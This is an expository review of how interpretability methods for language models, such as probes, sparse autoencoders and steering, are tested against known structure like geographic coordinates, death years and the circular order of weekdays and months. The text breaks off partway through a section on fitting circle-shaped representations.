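# Checking interpretability methods against independently known structure

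## What it means to check an interpretability method against known structure

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Nobody writes the rules the network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, but its developers don't know how it works. Interpretability methods are meant to explain part of this, usually by looking for where the network represents some property, such as a city's location or whether a request is harmful.

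An interpretability method returns a mathematical object, which may be a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, an entry in a dictionary of patterns, or a shape such as a ring. A researcher then names the object, but for most names there is no known correct answer to check against. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that faithful explanations of a network's parts are often hard to tell from merely plausible ones, and they cite several convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false.

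Interpretability methods can easily produce plausible results, even on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The then-standard analysis identified brain regions as responding to human emotion. The paper describes a similar experiment that gives the language model BERT random weights, runs 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and still predicts from its internal numbers, with some accuracy, whether a review is favourable. Quality scores that don't rely on known answers do not settle whether a result is correct either. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared the usual scores of this kind on image models and found that they did not correlate with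 one another. One remedy is to test a method first on a case where the answer is already known.

### The tools

A network's **activations** are the numbers that each layer computes for each piece of input. For example, when the smallest version of Llama-2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, processes the name "Los Angeles", each layer produces 4,096 numbers for the last piece of the name. A pattern in the activations that carries information about some property is a **representation** of that property. Some philosophers and neuroscientists reserve the word for patterns that the system also uses, but here it includes patterns that the system doesn't use.

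A **probe** is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a property off the activations. Suppose they have a thousand city names, each labeled "north" or "south" of the equator. A linear probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Training picks weights that make the sum positive for northern cities and negative for southern ones. The list of weights defines a direction in activation space, which is what people usually mean by "the direction for" a concept.

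A **static word embedding** is much simpler than a language model. It gives each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. The vector stays the same whatever sentence the word appears in. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives the example of "sharp", whose vector doesn't depend on whether the word describes a pain or a suit.

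A **sparse autoencoder** is a network that learns to express another network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or **feature**, has a direction in activation space and a strength that varies by input and is usually zero. For "Marseille", the sum might combine a feature active on French places, at strength 4, with a feature active on ports, at strength 2. Training uses no labels, so researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs where it is strong.

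Researchers use all of these tools only to observe the network. In an **intervention**, they change the activations while the network is running and watch the output. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, researchers take activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is", put them into a run on "the capital of France is", and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Steering is an intervention that pushes the activations towards a chosen value, for instance by adding a concept's direction to them.

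### What counts as known structure

Known structure is a set of relations among items, established independently of the model under study, such as the distances between cities, the order of the months, the position on a game board, or a family tree. To count as independent, the structure must be fixed before the study begins, because a researcher who can choose among twenty tables after seeing the activations will find one that fits. It must also come from somewhere other than the model or its training text. If a researcher asks a language model how alike various emotions are and then finds the same similarities in its activations, the match shows only that the model's answers are consistent with its activations. A table of similarities computed from word counts on the web has a weaker form of the same problem.

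Surveyors' coordinates meet both conditions, but the training text also contains geographic information. Writing about Marseille mentions other French towns more often than Peruvian ones, so even simple word counts partly reflect the map, and any test that uses the map has to allow for this.

Researchers can also plant structure in a model, for example by compiling a small program into its weights, so that they know what the network contains. When they use a map or a calendar as the reference instead, they know how the world is structured but not whether the model contains a matching structure.

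### Two ways of comparing

One way is to predict the known values from the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this for latitude and longitude, and their recipe has become standard. Run *n* place names through the model and stack the activations for the last piece of each name into a table **A**, with one row per place. Put the true latitudes and longitudes into a second table **Y**. Then find the weights **W** that solve

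Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term is the squared error of the predictions, and the second is the ridge regression penalty on large weights, whose strength is set by λ. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights can fit coincidences in the training places. The probe is scored on places not used in training, usually by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing the average every time, and negative for anything worse than that.

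Gurnee and Tegmark themselves describe how such a probe can mislead. If a model's activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could still score very well by assigning each place the latitude and longitude of the middle of its country. The probe would have learned those coordinates from its training labels, not from the model's activations. A partial check is to train the probe without one group of places, such as a whole country, and see where it puts them.

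The other way involves no fitting. Neuroscientists call it representational similarity analysis, which Nili, Wingfield and colleagues describe in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014). It characterizes a representation by a table of the distances between the responses to every pair of items, then compares that table with another one. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) applies it to 180 concepts, comparing a 180-by-180 table from a language model with one from brain scans. Each table is symmetric, so the score is the rank correlation between the entries below the diagonal in one table and the corresponding entries in the other.

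Four towns, A, B, C and D, lie along a straight road at 0, 10, 30 and 70 kilometres. The distances in the model are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Pair | Distance by road (km) | Rank | Distance in the model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 10 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| B–C | 20 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 |
| A–C | 30 | 3 | 0.40 | 2 |
| C–D | 40 | 4 | 0.95 | 5 |
| B–D | 60 | 5 | 0.85 | 4 |
| A–D | 70 | 6 | 1.00 | 6 |

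The ranks differ by one in four of the six pairs and match in the other two, so the squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's formula then gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35), or about 0.89.

This result is much weaker evidence than it looks. There are 24 ways to assign the four names to the four points in the model. Shuffling the names gives a small **null model**, a scrambled version in which the structure should not appear. The five wrong assignments that leave D in place score between 0.54 and 0.89, and one of them ties with the correct assignment. Most of the correlation comes from D being far from everything else. With 180 items there are 16,110 pairs, so chance is no longer a concern, but a model that only sorts items into distant clumps can still get a high score.

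The two comparisons fail in different ways. A probe can pick out two useful directions among thousands and ignore the rest, so it finds weak signals, but it may supply the geometry itself. The distance comparison cannot supply any geometry, but it counts everything in the activations, so it may miss a good map if the activations mostly reflect how famous a town is. Scores can also mislead even when the right answer is known. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that R² and similar measures depend on assumptions about the data and the network, and that they produce systematic false positives and false negatives where those assumptions fail.

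### Four questions for every case

1. Can the structure be read off the activations?
2. Does a simpler baseline give it too?
3. Does the model use it?
4. Does success here say anything about the method on other concepts?

Most of the evidence suggests that a good answer to one of these questions does not make a good answer to the next likely.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between containing information and containing it in a usable format. Their example is the retina. Its output contains enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process that output much further before a simple weighted sum could pick out the object's identity. A linear probe reads information off with a weighted sum, so it can fail because the information is in the wrong format, even when the information is present.

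A probe's success is ambiguous too, because a probe can separate cases perfectly and still respond to a second property. Klein (2026) gives a two-line proof in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if not, and let N be the same for the food. One probe outputs T and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to the others, so both probes rank every positive case above every negative one. But only the second probe's output changes when the food changes and the service stays the same. Klein found the same sensitivity in real probes on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, trained on reviews in which the two opinions agreed 90% of the time. Among probes statistically tied with the best for accuracy, rewriting only the remarks about food changed the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between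 good and bad service.

A **baseline** is a simpler representation or model put through the same test to show how much of the result it can reproduce. A copy of the network with random weights can reveal results that don't depend on training. Static word embeddings are a more demanding baseline because they contain real information about the world, though only what fixed word associations can hold. Barenholtz calls them a floor because whatever they achieve is possible without processing context. If they match the language model, the model may still contain a map, but the probe's accuracy is no longer evidence for one. The comparison also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. A model could rely heavily on information that the baseline also contains, or easily beat the baseline with information that never affects its output.

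A model can contain information without using it, so checking whether it uses the information requires a separate test. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who holds that a pattern represents something for a task only if the system uses the pattern's information to perform that task. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) give an unusually clear example in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained small networks on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. The rules determine the right answer at every position, as well as quantities such as the depth of nesting and the distance between two brackets in the nesting tree. Probes recovered both quantities. Deleting the directions the probes had found for them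 barely changed accuracy, while deleting random sets of directions of the same size reduced it substantially. The researchers then blocked the attention link from each closing bracket to its matching opener. Accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when they blocked a random link.

Even here, "unused" would be too strong, because further interventions by Sharma and colleagues indicated that the depth and distance directions help to set up that same attention link. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses a general weakness of deletion tests, which is that a network often has several routes to the same output, and when researchers cut one, another takes over. If an intervention changes the output as predicted, that is therefore much better evidence that the network uses what was altered than an unchanged output is that it doesn't.

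The opposite mismatch also occurs in image models that count objects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping middle-layer activations flips the model's answer, even though probes recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recover the count easily, but swapping the activations doesn't change the answer.

Researchers usually score sparse autoencoders by how closely a feature's direction matches a known one. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that a separate part of the autoencoder controls whether the feature activates on a given input, so a well-aligned feature may never activate when it should.

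A successful intervention also supports only limited claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate this with a model's refusal of harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal can be read from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say so for the prompts tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will hold against new attempts to get round it. An intervention can also affect more than its target. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, built sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Steering with the best autoencoder feature for one concept often shifted several others, even though most features responded to only one of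 the four.

The reason to check a method against known structure is to learn how well it will work where the structure is unknown. Klein's results suggest that a rule of thumb learned on one concept may not transfer to another. Across four pairs of concepts and two models, the rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and its sensitivity to the wrong concept ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, so more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive to the wrong concept in some settings and more sensitive in others.

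Sharkey and colleagues describe similarly uneven results for sparse autoencoders. One study found a single feature that was more accurate than the official labels of a standard language-task dataset. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for the refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one. A result on one concept can therefore fail to carry over because the concept is different or because the autoencoder was trained on different text, and researchers could not detect either problem from a good score on the map of the world.

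## Locations of places and dates of historical figures

The idea that ordinary text contains geographical information is older than large language models. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to map 50 large American cities from newspaper articles, on the theory that people tend to mention nearby cities together. They took samples of three to five million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* and counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph. Because two cities may never appear in the same paragraph, the researchers compressed the counts with latent semantic analysis, an early kind of static word embedding that gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. They then computed the similarity of every pair of cities and used multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a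 plane so that the distances between them matched the similarities as closely as possible.

The procedure isn't given any coordinates, so it can't learn the map from its labels as a probe can, but it also can't distinguish north from south. One axis of the resulting map correlated with longitude at 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper, and the other with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44. These maps were poor compared with the work of 28 students in Memphis, who marked the same cities on a nearly blank page. The students' average positions correlated with the true ones at 0.81 and 0.83. Still, the newspapers' text did contain geographic information, and this didn't come only from news stories opening with a city and its state. Louwerse and Zwaan also found correlations of 0.36 and 0.32 when they counted which cities occurred within a few words of each other in a trillion-word sample of the web.

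Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from three neural language models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) and, for comparison, from Word2Vec, a static embedding. As a null model, they trained the same probes on shuffled coordinates. With a linear probe, the error was lower than the null model's by 56% for the larger BERT, 50% for Word2Vec and 36% for GPT-2. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec showed the largest reduction, 67%. Average errors ranged from 2,500 to 5,000 km, which is accurate enough to identify the right continent but little more.

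### The Llama-2 probes

Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that those models were simply too small, since the largest had 345 million parameters. In 2023 they trained probes on the three sizes of Llama-2, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion, and on many more names. Their world dataset contains 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and buildings, whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. Two more datasets cover places in the United States and in New York City. The other three concern time: the year of death of 37,539 historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books since 1950, and the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. For each name they recorded the activations at the last piece and fitted the ridge probe. These are the R² scores on names outside the training set, at a layer 60% of the way through the model:

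| Model | World | United States | New York City | Historical figures | Songs, films, books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

Larger models score higher on every dataset. Within each model, scores rise through about the first half of the layers and then level off. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network never raised the score by more than 0.02 and sometimes lowered it, so a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the information the probes find. Putting a request for the latitude and longitude before the name made little difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by more than Gurnee and Tegmark had expected.

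To address their worry about country labels, they also trained probes with one whole country left out. They scored the predictions by proximity error. For Lyon, for example, this is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Lyon than Lyon's own predicted position is. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out of training. The probes placed the left-out countries in roughly the right direction on the map, but in the wrong place.

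Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has learned location and that the probe only memorizes the conversion into degrees. They conceded that the model could instead have a set of labels, including some for regions larger than a country. A probe trained without French places is still trained on places in Belgium and Switzerland, which share a good deal of vocabulary with French ones. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119, but the neighbouring centuries stayed in the training set.

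Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that Llama-2 has learned more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" and has the basic ingredients of a world model. They added that a map of places is not by itself a causal model of how the world works.

### The same names without a language model

Barenholtz measured how well the superficial statistics alone predict location and year of death. He used the same places and historical figures, with the same training and test split, and represented each name by the average of its words' static vectors. Three standard embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on places and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. His own probes on Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 and 0.78, almost exactly matching the original results.

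To see what such a probe could be using, he looked for words whose vectors are closer to the names of places further east or west. The names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places are closer to American universities such as Purdue and Baylor. Names of southern places are closer to words such as "dengue" and "mozambican". Although none of these words is a coordinate, closeness to a single word has a correlation of up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude, and a probe can add up hundreds of words.

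Averaged word vectors can't distinguish places that share a name. Paris in Texas gets the same vector as Paris in France unless the name includes the state. So Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, computed from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. These entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. The table uses only those items for every comparison and includes Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for latitude and the second for longitude.

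| Representation | R², places | Correlation within countries | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
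| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

On year of death, the entity vectors are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B. On places they match Pythia and fall 0.11 short of Llama-2.

The R² scores make the entity vectors look more accurate than they are, though. Pythia has about the same R² on places but less than half the median error. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can lower it as much as many moderate ones, and Pythia evidently makes fewer moderate errors and more very large ones. Llama-2's median error is lower still, at 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors.

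Barenholtz also acknowledges that the comparison favors the entity vectors over the language models. Each vector already represents a specific place, such as one particular Paris, while Llama-2 has to infer the place from its name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the place names. The result still shows that once the right place is identified, fixed word associations are enough for most of the probe's score.

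Llama-2's advantage doesn't come only from having more numbers per name, 4,096 against 300 for the static embeddings. Compressing its activations to 300 numbers lowered R² only from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, on the slightly larger set of places that GloVe covers. Averaging the vectors that Llama-2 assigns to the pieces of a name, before any processing, gave 0.53 and 0.60, about the same as the static embeddings. So the network's layers contribute to the higher scores, but these comparisons don't show what the layers add.

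### What a country label is worth

Barenholtz measured how well country labels alone predict a place's coordinates. His predictor, which he calls an oracle, receives each place's true country and returns the average coordinates of that country's places in the training set. On the held-out places, its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any Llama-2 model, including the one with 70 billion parameters.

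An example with six cities shows why. Lisbon, Porto and Faro have longitudes of about −9, −9 and −8 degrees, and Tokyo, Kobe and Sapporo are at about 140, 135 and 141. The average of all six is 65, and the squared distances from that average add up to roughly 32,600. Suppose a predictor gives −8.7 for every Portuguese city and 138.7 for every Japanese one. Its squared errors add up to about 21, so R² is 1 − 21/32,600, or 0.999. The predictor puts Kobe and Sapporo at the same longitude, though they are more than a thousand kilometres apart, but this barely lowers R². Across the whole dataset, only 3% to 4% of the variation in coordinates lies within countries, so missing all of that variation lowers R² by only 0.03 to 0.04.

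Dates are an even more extreme case. Death years spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, while those of the figures with entity vectors have a standard deviation of 482 years. Variation within centuries is therefore about (29/482)², or 0.4%, of the total, and predicting from the correct century alone gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. Llama-2-7B falls well short of that. On the figures that GloVe covers, half of its predictions miss by more than 95 years, so it often gets the century wrong. No representation orders people usefully within centuries. The correlation is 0.12 for Llama-2 and 0.14 for the entity vectors.

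A better test of a map is whether it orders places correctly within a country, such as putting Sapporo north of Kobe. The within-country correlations in the table measure this. They are computed after subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, so the country oracle scores zero by construction. Llama-2's correlations of 0.36 and 0.24 are clearly higher than those of the other representations, but still weak. Barenholtz also moved each of Llama-2's predictions to the average predicted position for its country. This removed all the ordering within countries, but R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, which means that most of the scatter the probe produces within a country is error.

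One further result weakens the case that Llama-2 has country labels and little else. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a weighted sum could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on what was left. As expected, its R² fell to 0.01 or less, but it ordered places within countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. This is probably because the original probe used its weights mainly to tell countries apart, since nearly all the variation is between countries. When he also removed what static vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39.

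I think this is the paper's best evidence that Llama-2 contains geographic information that is finer than country level and mostly absent from the word vectors. That information may still not be a map, because encoding each place's province or state would be enough to produce the same kind of result, for the same reason that country labels produce a good world map.

### Leaving out whole continents

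If latitude and longitude could each be computed as a weighted sum of the activations, a probe trained on four continents should work on the fifth. Barenholtz tested this by leaving out Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania in turn and pooling the predictions. For every representation, the probes did worse than guessing the average. R² for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 with Llama-2-7B, −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 with the entity vectors. With the Americas left out, the median longitude error for Llama-2 was 152 degrees, most of the way to the opposite side of the globe.

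The test itself may explain part of this failure. Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 in the middle of the Pacific, and no weighted sum of positions on a sphere gives longitude, so even a model with a perfect internal globe would fail. Latitude is much closer to a weighted sum, since it is height along the globe's axis, somewhat stretched near the poles. Yet with Europe left out, Llama-2's median error in latitude was 34 degrees, about the distance from Paris to the Sahara's southern edge. The particular weights that the probe found failed, and different weights might carry over better. But Gurnee and Tegmark's original result gives no reason to expect this, because leaving out a single country is a much easier test.

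The language models do better on dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures by year of death into five blocks of equal size and held out each block in turn. Llama-2 had an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors he tested scored below zero. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2's median error was 97 years, compared with 183 for GloVe. Llama-2's median error was 337 years on the most recent block, where the probe had to extrapolate beyond the dates it was trained on. An R² of 0.19 is low, but the language models pass a test of generalization that the static vectors fail, and more accurate sorting into centuries already covered in training can't explain the difference.

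The largest model in these comparisons is Llama-2-7B, which was small even in 2023. Larger models may well encode more than country and century labels, and running the same baselines on them would test this.

### Changing the location

To find out whether a model uses any of this information, researchers have to intervene.

Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They held one of these "time neurons" in Llama-2-7B at a series of fixed values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing the value changed the predicted decade in all three cases. They also switched off single "space neurons" and, for each one, found the ten passages where this most worsened the model's predictions. For one neuron, these were mostly descriptions of climate, such as the official code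 for a tropical savanna, which would fit a neuron that tracks latitude and one that tracks tropical weather equally well. Because the passages are the worst cases for each neuron, they don't show how much the model depends on it in general.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on the location itself. They trained probes on GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and gave it prompts stating that a city "is located in the country of". Halfway through the network they repeatedly adjusted the city's activations **h** by the rule

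**h** ← **h** − ∂L/∂**h**

where L is the error in the location that the probe reads. Each step moves the activations towards values from which the probe would read the true location. Reversing the sign moves them away. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, singles out this experiment as the kind of test that the question needs, because it strengthens or weakens the match between the activations and the real map and then looks at the answers.

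After 80 steps towards the true location, accuracy had improved by 0.0018, but after 80 steps away from it, accuracy had fallen to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better location information couldn't help. That is possible, but steps away from the truth can continue indefinitely, and enough of them will produce activations unlike any the later layers have received before. Random noise did no harm in a related experiment, so the direction of the change does matter. However, the model's task was to name the country, and a direction that separates latitudes and longitudes also separates countries. Damage along that direction would ruin the answer whether the model has a map or a list of labels.

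A more informative test is to change a city's encoded location to a chosen place and check whether the answer changes to match. Chen and colleagues tried this with Tokyo, pushing its activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. Here they took the answer from a separate classifier trained to predict the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. The scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, as expected from the countries' locations, but not by enough to change the answer.

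Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, changed Llama-2's answers about people and places by editing its activations. They looked for directions in the activations that predict the number the model gives for a property such as birth year or longitude, then added increasing amounts of each direction and recorded the new answers. Without editing, Llama-2-13B correctly says that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Adding more of a "birth year" direction moves the answer to 1929, then 1957, then 1968. Across 100 people not used to find the direction, the rank correlation between the amount added and the year in the answer averaged 0.84. For longitude, the average was only 0.55.

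Steering had large side effects. Steering birth year also shifted the answers about year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. That could be reasonable, since someone born later usually dies later. But Heinzerling and Inui found similar spillover between properties in general. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was much smaller, 0.65 against 0.53. They tentatively suggest that the smaller model has something like a shared direction for "larger number", which it converts into years, degrees or metres depending on the question. If so, the direction affects the answer without being specifically about time or place.

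In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) took Gemma 2 2B's activations from prompts placing a British town "near the city of" somewhere and inserted them into prompts with a stated distance, such as "two hundred miles from". In their preliminary results, the effect was strongest in the early layers, at the end of the number. This is some evidence of how the model processes distances, but it reveals little about whether the model represents where the towns are.

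*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) concerns the positions of objects in briefly described scenes. Steering an object's position changed the model's answer in 74.3% of cases overall. It worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", but in 79% of cases for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". If the model used a single coordinate for depth, steering an object backwards should work about as well as steering it forwards.

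### Models trained on nothing but space

The clearest results come from small models that never see ordinary text, which removes the problem of word associations. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained models on the answers to geometry questions about 5,075 real cities. The cities appear only as codes, in lines such as dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769, and the models never see a coordinate. For most of the tasks, probes could recover the coordinates from the trained models. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the cities formed a recognizable world map along the directions in which the activations varied most, so the map was visible without a probe. A small network can therefore learn a map when a map helps with its training tasks.

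Park then tested whether the model used the same map for all seven tasks. He added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and continued training with a single type of question about them. If the tasks shared a map, learning where Atlantis is from one type of question should have been enough to answer the others. Training on angles improved the model's answers across the other tasks, but after training on distances it could use the new cities only in questions about distance. A map can therefore be readable from a model that fails to add new places to it properly.

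*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports the most successful relocation so far, in a model trained on taxi routes. The model receives a starting point, a destination and the first move, and has to give the next move. When the taxi reached one intersection, the researchers subtracted the activation direction for that intersection and added the one for another, from which a different move leads to the same destination. For 99.3% of the 4,202 intersections they could test, the model gave the right move for the new position in at least one trial, and for 94.0% it did so in more than half the trials. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because just damaging the activations would not produce the correct move for a different intersection.

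Directions taken from probes worked much less well, with a success rate of at most 59.0% at any layer. The best direction for reading a position is evidently not the best for changing it. The attempt to move Tokyo to Buenos Aires used a probe, so its weak effect may understate how much GPT-Neo uses location.

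## Weekdays and months arranged in a circle

The probes for places and dates are trained on the true answers, so part of any map they produce may come from those labels. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the known structure of the calendar without giving their method any labels. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they searched for concepts that a language model represents with more than one direction. They found the days of the week arranged in a ring in the right order, and the months of the year in another ring.

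Much interpretability research assumes that each concept has a single direction and a strength along it. This works for a property such as how formal a text is, but it works poorly for weekdays, because a line that starts with Monday puts Sunday at the opposite end. A circle puts the two days next to each other, but it needs two dimensions.

### How Engels and colleagues found the circles

Engels and colleagues needed a rule for when a two-dimensional pattern represents one thing rather than two, since any two numbers can be plotted against each other. They call a pattern reducible if some rotation of the axes splits it either into two statistically independent coordinates, as in their example of the latitude and longitude of places, or into parts that never occur together, such as separate directions for different breeds of dog. A ring is irreducible. However you rotate it, knowing one coordinate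 narrows the other to at most two values.

Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so the researchers computed two scores. For the separability index, they rotated the plane through 1,000 angles, measured how much information one coordinate gives about the other at each angle, and kept the smallest value. For the mixture index, they looked for the narrow band across the plane that contains the most points and recorded the share of points inside it. A ring should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

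The search itself starts from a sparse autoencoder. Two features are enough to describe a plane, but then both would have to be active for almost every weekday, and training penalizes active features. It is cheaper to learn many features that point to different parts of the ring, so that only a few are active at a time. Neighbouring features then have similar directions, which makes them easy to group:

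1. Group the autoencoder's features by the angles between their directions.
2. Run text through the model and rebuild each activation from the features of one group only, skipping any activation for which the whole group is inactive.
3. Find the directions in which the rebuilt activations vary most, called principal components, and plot them two at a time.
4. Look at the plots, or compute the two scores.

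This procedure recovered both rings almost exactly from artificial data containing two. The researchers then applied it to about 25,000 features from the smallest GPT-2 model, sorted them into 1,000 groups, and inspected about 500 of the groups by eye. The most interesting were the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 groups and found the weekdays and months again, but nothing else as clear. Mistral's rings also included "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

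The rings usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component mostly reflects how strongly the group is active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

The automatic scores alone would not have singled out these groups. When Engels and colleagues combined the two scores, weekdays ranked 9th of the 1,000 groups, years 15th and months 28th. Combining the scores another way ranked months 105th. The researchers don't know whether the other high-scoring groups represent something they failed to recognize. They recognized the rings because they already knew the calendar. A ring of unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar order would have been much easier to miss.

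### How surprising the right order is

With Monday fixed at the top of the ring, the other six days can be arranged in 6! = 720 ways. Counting mirror images as the same order leaves 360. The same calculation for twelve months gives 11!/2 = 19,958,400 orders.

The researchers looked at the first four principal components, which make six planes. If the items were in random order, the chance of seeing the correct circular order in at least one plane would be no more than 6 in 360, or 1 in 60, for weekdays and about 1 in 3.3 million for months. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the weekdays, which appeared in order in two models, and a far less likely one for the months.

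The right order doesn't show that the ring is closed, though. Points along a horseshoe come in the same order as points around a circle, but the last one isn't next to the first. Engels and colleagues describe the plot of years as circular, but 1999 does not lead back to 1900, and later researchers describe the same pattern as a U.

### Testing the circle against other shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, test which of several proposed manifolds fits best, so their method can show that another shape fits better than a circle. A manifold here is a curve or surface in activation space along which a model arranges the values of one concept.

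Each date prompt describes three people who each do something on a different day, and ends with a question such as who did it first. The prompt's label is the date that goes with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December. The method then has five steps.

1. State a shape as a formula for the distance between two dates. If their labels differ by δ, the distance is δ on a line, 2 sin(πδ/2) on a semicircle, and 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) on a circle.
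2. Use multidimensional scaling, the technique that turned newspaper counts into a map of American cities, to convert these distances into ideal positions.
3. Fit a linear map from the activations to the ideal positions by ridge regression, as in the probes for latitude and longitude.
4. Apply the map to prompts left out of the fitting, and compute the stress S = Σ(d̂ − d)² / Σd², where d̂ is the distance between two mapped points and d is the ideal distance.
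5. Repeat with the other shapes and see which has the lowest stress.

The formulas disagree most about the turn of the year:

| Pair of dates | δ | Line | Semicircle | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January and 2 April | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.41 |
| 1 January and 2 July | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 1 January and 31 December | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

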